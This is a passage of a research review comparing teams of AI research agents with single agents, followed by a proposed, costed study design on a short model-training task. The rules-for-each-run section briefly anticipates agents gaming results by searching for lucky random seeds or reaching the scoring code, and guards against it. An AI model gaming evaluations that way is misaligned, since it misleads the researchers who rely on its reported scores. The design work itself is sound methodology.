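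The fixed teams did as badly as the independent agents, even though they shared everything and could comment on each other's work. Twice, the analysts concluded that a group's main idea had failed and called for a change, but the rules didn't allow one. The fixed teams' poor results could mean that regrouping is very valuable, or that the researchers had chosen poor groups.

Gao and colleagues ran two more versions to separate these explanations. Neither could regroup during the run.

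| How the groups formed | Regrouping | Best val_bpb |
|---|---|---|
| Set in advance | No | 0.9833 |
| Agents discussed and chose them | No | 0.9806 |
| Copied from the full team's run, with its hypotheses | No | 0.9794 |
| Agents discussed and chose them | Yes | 0.9777 |

At face value, better initial groups account for 0.0039 of the 0.0056 difference, and regrouping accounts for the remaining 0.0017. This is a fairly careful test because the groups were copied, so both teams started with the same division of work and only one could change it.

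But each version ran once, and the full team's three repeats differed from one another by as much. After fifty experiments, about as many as the version with copied groups ran, two of those repeats had scores of 0.9795 or worse, so the team that couldn't regroup was level with or ahead of them at the same point. Gao and colleagues note that the gap is more than twice the seed noise, but that test doesn't account for how much whole searches vary.

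The two-agent team is another reason for doubt, since it reached the same score with almost nothing to regroup.

The evidence against groups set in advance is stronger, since 0.9833 is well outside the range of the full team's runs, but one unlucky run or one unsuitable set of groups could still explain the result. A better test would use several sets of groups and run each more than once. The losses from removing analysts and from removing discussion are in between. The team without analysts and the team without discussion both finished about 0.002 behind the full team's worst repeat, which is probably a real difference, but the 0.0003 gap between them is not meaningful.

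### The same removals on biomedical tasks

Gao and colleagues repeated the four removals on three tasks from BioML-Bench. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Task | No analysts | No discussion | Fixed teams | Independent agents | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules that block hERG | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 | 0.867 |
| Communication between cells | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 | 0.924 |
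| Binding to proteins in blood plasma | 0.813 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.873 |

The full team came first on all four tasks, including Karpathy's. If all five versions were equally good, one chosen in advance would do this only once in 625 times, so the result is good evidence that something in the full design helps.

The full team's score of 0.867 on hERG is the best of three runs. The average of those runs was 0.853, the same as the independent agents' score, so the agents may have gained nothing from communicating on this task.

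On hERG, the most damaging change was removing the analysts; on plasma binding, it was removing discussion; and on cell communication, it was isolating the agents. Gao and colleagues take this variation as a sign that each part guards against a different kind of failure. But noisy single runs would also produce this variation. The plasma test set has only 34 molecules, so a few bad predictions could change the correlation considerably.

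### What the members of a flat team share

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of communication from that of extra attempts more cleanly, because they gave every agent the same time whether it worked alone or in a team. On Graph Node Classification, teams of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten lone agents scored 69.1, so the teams' lead can't come from having more attempts.

Wang and colleagues analysed about 167,000 forum posts from 707 team runs to see what the agents exchanged. Most posts report what an agent tried and what it scored, with short labels such as WIN or FAIL. The instructions had encouraged agents to post clear successes and failures with the exact change and the measured score, and to look through the list of titles before each new experiment, but reading and posting were voluntary.

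Teams also developed habits that weren't in their instructions. On the groundwater task, 86% of teams began announcing experiments before running them so that teammates wouldn't duplicate them. This worked only partly. In two runs where the researchers could match announcements to submissions, 43% of announcements reserved an untested setting that the announcing agent then tried within two minutes, but a third named a setting that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

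The agents also copied each other quickly. In one team of nine, after an agent posted about a new best solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine agents finished with the same score. Copying spreads a good result but leaves fewer agents looking for a different one. Across the groundwater and node-classification runs, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed.

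This visible cooperation is not a reliable sign of a better result. Agents reserved experiments and copied solutions most often on the groundwater task, yet the average team there scored 76.5, below the 79.9 scored by the best of ten lone agents. Teams also lost on one of the GPU programming tasks, because almost every attempt failed and the agents had few useful results to share.

### Why a manager lowered scores

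Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager that directed nine workers. Managed teams did worse than both flat teams and independent agents at every budget on all three tasks in the comparison. The best of ten managed teams scored only 68.4 on the groundwater task.

The change added a manager and removed the forum, so either could explain the gap between managed and flat teams. But independent agents also had no forum and still did better than the managed teams, so the management itself must have done harm. Wang and colleagues blame the bottleneck, because workers sit idle until the manager replies and a finding reaches other workers only if the manager passes it on. A manager might do less damage in a team that kept its forum, but nobody has tested this on these tasks.

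In five of the 707 runs, one agent in a flat team acted as leader, giving most of the instructions addressed to named teammates throughout the run. In a five-agent team on the groundwater task, the leader took charge eight minutes after a teammate found a promising region. It divided up the next steps and settled a disagreement with a single experiment, having said beforehand how it would interpret the result. It also told one teammate to hold back for about fifty minutes, and that agent's submissions fell by more than half. The team finished fourth of ten, so strong leadership didn't obviously help or hurt.

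### Sharing with and without roles

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, tested roles more directly. Their system also has a leader, but the leader advises researchers, who keep working instead of waiting for orders. Each researcher works on the whole task. A role is written guidance on which ideas to pursue, what earlier projects found and which procedures to use.

Four agents tried to write fast GPU programs in three arrangements: working independently, sharing their findings, and sharing findings with a different role for each agent. The table shows the final program's run time in milliseconds, so lower is better.

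| Language model | Problem | Independent | Sharing | Sharing and roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | L1P63 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6-Astra | L2P71 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6-Astra | L3P10 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| GPT-6-Astra | L3P19 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | L1P63 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | L2P71 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | L3P19 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

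Luna failed on L3P10 in all three arrangements, which leaves seven cases to compare. Sharing alone helped in five of them and hurt in two, both with Luna, the weaker model. In one of those two, the program became 31% slower. If sharing were equally likely to help or hurt, it would help in at least five of seven cases about 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that sharing helps by itself.

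Zhou and colleagues suggest that sharing findings can do harm because a finding often holds only for one version of a program or one range of inputs, and an agent that isn't told this may apply it where it doesn't work. They therefore ask agents to send each finding with its conditions and any remaining doubts. The leader may pass an unsolved problem to only one additional agent, to avoid distracting the whole team.

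Sharing with roles was best in all seven cases. If the three arrangements were equally good and the cases independent, this would happen about once in 2,200 times. This is convincing evidence that sharing with roles is better, even without repeated runs, but the sizes of its gains over independent work, from 1.9% to 27.5%, are uncertain.

The experiment can't separate the value of different roles from the value of the knowledge that comes with them. That would require a version in which all four agents receive the same guidance, and another in which agents have roles but don't share. The paper's larger comparison, between the whole system and a lone agent, doesn't separate them either. On GPU programs, the lone agent and each researcher in the team had an hour, so the team had several times as much working time.

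### Where coding teams should use their workers

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) studied which stage of a project benefits most from extra agents. On ProgramBench, an agent receives a working program without its source code and must work out how it behaves, then write its own version. Hidden tests score the result. A lead agent can hand work to others during planning, coding or checking.

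Teams in which every agent used the strong model GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than one such agent, but cost three to seven times as much. To compare arrangements, Samway and colleagues calculate how much each added dollar improves the score:

$$\eta_c = \frac{R_c - R_{\text{solo}}}{C_c - C_{\text{solo}}}$$

Here $R_c$ and $C_c$ are the average score and cost of arrangement $c$, and $R_{\text{solo}}$ and $C_{\text{solo}}$ are those of the lone agent. Using workers for planning gained 3.8 points per extra $100, and no other use of them gained more than 2.4. A lead agent that delegated only planning did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost.

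Adding planners kept raising the score up to sixteen, but adding coders and checkers brought no further gain beyond four. Planning here mostly means running the original program with different inputs to see what it does. Several agents can do this at once without interfering with each other, but the code they write has to fit together.

The difference between planning and coding was greater with cheap workers. When a strong lead used the weaker model Luna for planning, the team gained 51 points per extra $100, but when it used Luna for coding, the team scored lower than the strong agent alone. A team with sixteen cheap planners came within 1.4 points of the all-strong team and cost 70% less.

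Letting agents send messages while they worked didn't raise scores. In the strong teams, about 84% of messages went to the lead, which would have received each worker's final report anyway. All-Luna teams scored 4 to 7 points lower with messaging. These findings are compatible with the AutoScientists result, where the team without discussion did worse, because discussion there also decided who would work on what.

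The best stage for extra workers depends on the task. On Commit0, a smaller benchmark that supplies the file layout and the tests, little is left to plan, and extra workers helped most with coding. The main comparison also gives the lone agent only one attempt, so it doesn't show whether three to seven solo attempts would have been a better use of the same money.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

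Whether a team helps can depend on the task. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises a Google study of 180 agent configurations. On financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and competitors separately, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On planning problems where each step changes what is possible in the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. A model based on measurable task features correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out tasks.

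The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that only the coordination varied, while the prompts, tools and compute budgets stayed the same. Fixed budgets help explain the losses, because when one step must follow another, a team can't save time by working on both at once but still uses part of its budget on messages. The paper behind both accounts, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), has since grown to cover 260 configurations.

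A research loop has features of both groups. Agents can test different changes to the same champion at the same time, just as analysts can study separate parts of a company. But the improvements must be combined in one program, and each accepted change affects which later changes will work.

Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, give a mathematical account of this problem. Suppose two agents each control one number, and the loss, which should be as small as possible, is

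$$F(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2 - 2)^2$$

Both numbers start at 0, so the loss is 4. If one agent alone changes its number to 3, the loss falls to 1, but if both agents do so, it rises to 16.

A coordinator can avoid this by accepting changes together only if they affect separate parts of the problem. Let $g_b$ be the gain from agent $b$'s change alone, and sort the agents into $\kappa$ groups so that no two agents in the same group interact. If the coordinator accepts all the changes from the group with the largest total gain, the loss falls by at least

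$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_b g_b$$

If none of the changes interact, one group is enough and the team keeps every gain, but if they all interact, each agent needs its own group and the team can safely accept only one change per round.

Karpathy's task is close to the second case, because all changes draw on the same five minutes of training. Some changes help only in combination. In one AutoScientists run, widening the network also corrected the scale of a learning rate, and the agents attributed most of the gain to that correction. A team with separate groups for architecture and learning rates could miss such a combination.

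The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, and real changes often combine better than that. A team can check how well the changes combine by testing the merged program, which takes another experiment. Telling agents how their choices affect others also helps. Ilin and Richtárik had three agents plan routes for robots that share a floor. The team avoided collisions in every run when each agent learned which of its routes conflicted with the others', but rarely did without that information.

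The protein problem may have been easier to divide, since agents could add new predictors and reshape the measurements largely independently. This could explain the team's clearer lead there, though nobody has measured how strongly the changes interact on either task. On Karpathy's task, extra agents should help most with finding the next improvement, because they can test many candidates against the current best version at once. They can do less to shorten the chain of improvements, because each step starts from the result of the last.

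## What would a fair comparison look like in practice?

A small laboratory could compare a team with a strong single agent on Karpathy's five-minute task using about 1,000 GPU-hours of training. Two-thirds of that time would go to four systems that start from the same program. The rest would go to a second stage, in which two of them continue from each other's best programs. Renting the GPUs would cost roughly $7,000, and the language models could cost more.

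### The four arms

Each arm gets ten runs, enough to detect a gap of about 0.0013 val_bpb. Each run lasts 200 experiments, and the lab reads the champion's score after 50, 100 and 200.

| Arm | How it uses 200 experiments | Results its agents can read |
|---|---|---|
| Long loop | One agent in one continuous session | Everything it has tried |
| Fresh starts | The same agent, with its conversation cleared every 25 experiments | Everything it has tried |
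| Independent loops | Four loops of 50 experiments, one after another, with the best result kept | Only those of the current loop |
| Team | Nine AutoScientists agents that share a champion | Everything the team has tried |

The fresh starts follow the version that Cai and colleagues tested without forking, but come more often. With their longer interval, the first fresh start would come after experiment 66, so the first two arms would still be identical at the first checkpoint. The interval of 25 experiments is a guess, and the lab should test it on another task first.

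Running the independent loops one after another makes their checkpoints easy to interpret, because the checkpoints show the best result from one, two and four complete loops. If all four ran in parallel, each loop would have completed only 12 or 13 experiments by the first checkpoint.

The team's instructions should state from the start that only the team's result counts. *Athanor* describes a campaign in which four agents shared no notes or model checkpoints for almost 16 hours. The operator then told them that the final result would be the team's, and 56 seconds later one agent fetched a teammate's checkpoint. Without that instruction, a team might behave like a set of independent agents.

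All four arms use the same version of one language model, the same coding tools, and the acceptance rule from AutoScientists. They also get a script that lists the settings no experiment has varied, so that the analysts' checklist doesn't give the team an advantage. Akhbari's list of system components, from the agents' starting information to the scoring, is useful for finding any remaining differences.

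Web access stays off because published papers describe changes that work on this task. A recent language model may still have learned some of these changes in training, which would help every arm but leave less room for any one of them to outperform the others.

### Rules for each run

Before the study, the lab trains the starting program ten times on its own machines. This gives the starting score and an estimate of the seed noise, which every arm uses in its acceptance rule. The software that launches the experiments chooses the random seeds, so an agent can't search for a lucky one.

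Crashed runs count as experiments, and so do repeat runs to confirm a small gain. An edit that fails a quick check before training doesn't count, but the log records it. If an agent ends its session early, the software restarts it with a short prompt to continue. No agent knows how many experiments it will get, so none can plan its work around a particular checkpoint.

The lab runs the study in ten blocks. In each block, every arm runs once on the same machine, in random order, so a machine that produces unusually high or low scores affects all arms equally.

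For every experiment, the log records:

- the code change, the seed and the score
- GPU time, with training separate from waiting
- tokens of each price type, and their cost
- elapsed time
- any failure, sorted as Shen and colleagues do into edits in the wrong format, edits that fail the check and programs that crash in training

The lab can also use these records to plot the results against spending or elapsed time without new runs. The comparison by spending can only extend to the total spent by the cheapest arm, and the multi-agent team may reach that amount well before its 200th experiment.

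The lab publishes the following decisions before the first run:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Primary budget | Number of experiments |
| Main comparison | Team against fresh starts after 200 experiments |
| Test for growth | Change in the team's lead between experiments 100 and 200 |
| Target score | The long loop's score after 50 experiments in a pilot run |
| Stopping rule | 200 experiments, or three times the arm's expected language-model cost |
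| Run that stops early | Its last champion counts at all later checkpoints |
| Hardware failure | Repeat the experiment without charging it to the budget |

The spending limit is meant to stop agents that keep thinking without submitting anything. The other comparisons between arms are secondary, and the lab reports all of them.

After the runs, the lab trains the champion from each checkpoint with five new seeds and scores it on the usual text and on text that no agent has used. The analysis uses only these new scores. In the *Athanor* campaign, the agents re-evaluated 23 of their best models, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. For the independent loops, the lab picks the best loop by its original score, then reports the new score of that loop's program.

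### What it costs

The first stage takes

$$4 \text{ arms} \times 10 \text{ runs} \times 200 \text{ experiments} \times 5 \text{ minutes} \approx 667 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

of training. The rental figures in the table also include the time GPUs spend waiting for agents. They assume the 9.7 minutes per experiment that Gao and colleagues measured for their team, which is probably too slow for the single loops, and a price of $3.49 per GPU-hour.

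| Part | Training runs | GPU-hours of training | GPU-hours rented | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8,000 | 667 | 1,293 | $4,510 |
| Second stage | 4,000 | 333 | 647 | $2,260 |
| New scores for the champions | 800 | 67 | 67 | $230 |
| Total | 12,800 | 1,067 | 2,007 | $7,000 |

With four GPUs, each doing a separate run, the first stage would take about two weeks.

The cost of the language models is much less certain. The AutoScientists bills for the two imaging tasks give a rough range. A run of 200 experiments would take about twice the sixteen hours allowed for those tasks. If costs rise in proportion, the team's ten runs would cost $4,000 to $10,000, and each of the other arms would cost $800 to $5,400. A pilot with 50 experiments per arm would take 17 GPU-hours of training and give a better estimate. Its results would stay out of the final analysis.

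### Testing for a growing gap

Let $b_T(t)$ and $b_S(t)$ be the average val_bpb of the team's and the single agent's champions after $t$ experiments. Lower is better, so the team's lead is $G(t) = b_S(t) - b_T(t)$. Between experiments 100 and 200, the lead changes by

$$G(200) - G(100) = \big[b_T(100) - b_T(200)\big] - \big[b_S(100) - b_S(200)\big]$$

The first bracket is the team's average improvement between the two checkpoints, and the second is the single agent's. Each run contributes one number, its own improvement, and the lab tests whether the average differs between teams and single agents.

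The invented results below show why the final lead can't answer this question.

| Lead after 50 | Lead after 100 | Lead after 200 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | The team is ahead, but its lead is not growing |
| 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | The lead grew early, then levelled off |
| −0.0010 | 0.0000 | 0.0010 | The lead is growing, though it is the smallest of the three at the end |

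The number of experiments doubles from one checkpoint to the next, so a lead that grows by the same amount with each doubling would grow as much from 50 to 100 experiments as from 100 to 200.

If the runs' improvements have a standard deviation of 0.0010, ten runs per arm would measure the change in the lead to within about 0.001 either way. The study could then detect a change of about 0.0013, which is as large as the AutoScientists team's whole lead after fifty experiments, but it could easily miss slower growth. If the result is close to zero, the lab can rule out growth of 0.0015 but not of 0.0005, and should report that instead of concluding that the lead has levelled off.

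### The second stage

The second stage uses the team and the arm with fresh starts. Each continues from its own champion and from the other's, with ten runs of 100 experiments for each of the four combinations:

$$2 \text{ systems} \times 2 \text{ champions} \times 10 \text{ runs} \times 100 \text{ experiments} \times 5 \text{ minutes} \approx 333 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

A lab that mainly wants to check the published result should use the long loop instead of fresh starts.

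The two champions should have nearly equal scores after retraining. If the team's final programs are all better than the single agent's, the lab can take a champion from an earlier point in one of the team's runs.

With the same standard deviation of 0.0010, this stage would measure both the team's general advantage and the home advantage to within about 0.0006. If home advantage accounts for half of the 0.0047 difference Gao and colleagues found, this stage would clearly detect it.

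### A cheaper version

A lab with one consumer graphics card could run only the team and the arm with fresh starts, with five runs of 100 experiments per arm. Training would take 83 GPU-hours, and the whole comparison would take about a week if each experiment takes 9.7 minutes in total. Shen and colleagues have already adapted the task to an RTX 3090, with a smaller batch and a quarter of the evaluation text.

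This version can also estimate a third arm without additional runs, using a method that Wang and colleagues use. Five single-agent runs form ten pairs. Averaging the better result from each pair after 50 experiments per run estimates what two independent loops would achieve with 100 experiments in total.

The savings rule out several conclusions:

- The study could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.002 or more, if scores on this card vary as much as on an H100.
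- It could test for growth only between experiments 50 and 100, and only for changes of about the same size.
- Without the long loop, it couldn't show whether fresh starts help.
- It couldn't separate the team's general advantage from its home advantage. Adding the crossed starts with three runs per combination would take another 100 GPU-hours.
- Its scores would not be comparable with those from an H100.

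It could still show whether the team has a large lead over a single agent that gets regular fresh starts.

### Could an existing testbed host the study?

FML-bench, which Zou and colleagues built, already has much of what the study needs. It counts experiments the same way, hides the test data, logs tokens and elapsed time, and includes a version of Karpathy's loop. The lab would have to double the limit of 100 experiments and add the five-minute task, the team and a shared record of past experiments. Using one of the benchmark's own tasks would avoid some of this work, but each experiment can take up to 40 minutes, and at that length the first stage would need 5,333 GPU-hours.

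The benchmark also reports a late-gain fraction, the share of a run's improvement that comes in the second half. This can't replace the test for growth, because the team's lead can grow even when both fractions are equal. For example, if the team improves by 0.020 in total and the single agent by 0.010, and each makes 20% of its improvement in the second half, the team's lead grows by 0.002 in that half.

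The system in *Athanor* was built for a much larger task, in which agents turn a raw language model with four billion parameters into a useful assistant. Its software keeps the scoring out of the agents' reach and records every job, cost and model. It can also resume an agent's session on a new machine, which was necessary three times in the 104-hour campaign because the computing platform took back a machine an agent was using.

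Running the whole study on the system's own task would be far too expensive for a small lab. One campaign used 3,086 GPU-hours, about three times as much as both stages of the proposed study combined, and forty campaigns would cost about $470,000. Ten campaigns stopped after $1,100 each would cost $11,000. By that point in the 3,086-hour campaign, the agents had raised the model's score from 16 to about 50, and it eventually reached 66. The shorter campaigns could therefore compare early progress, but not what happens once progress slows.

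The five-minute task could run on the same software, but the lab would have to add a limit on experiments and a common acceptance rule. The developers removed a similar control, an approval step for each experiment, because in their experience it held back stronger agents.

Extending the public AutoScientists code would probably take the least work. It already runs the team on this task and includes launch scripts for the published experiments. The lab would mainly need to add the fresh starts, the common rules and the more detailed log.
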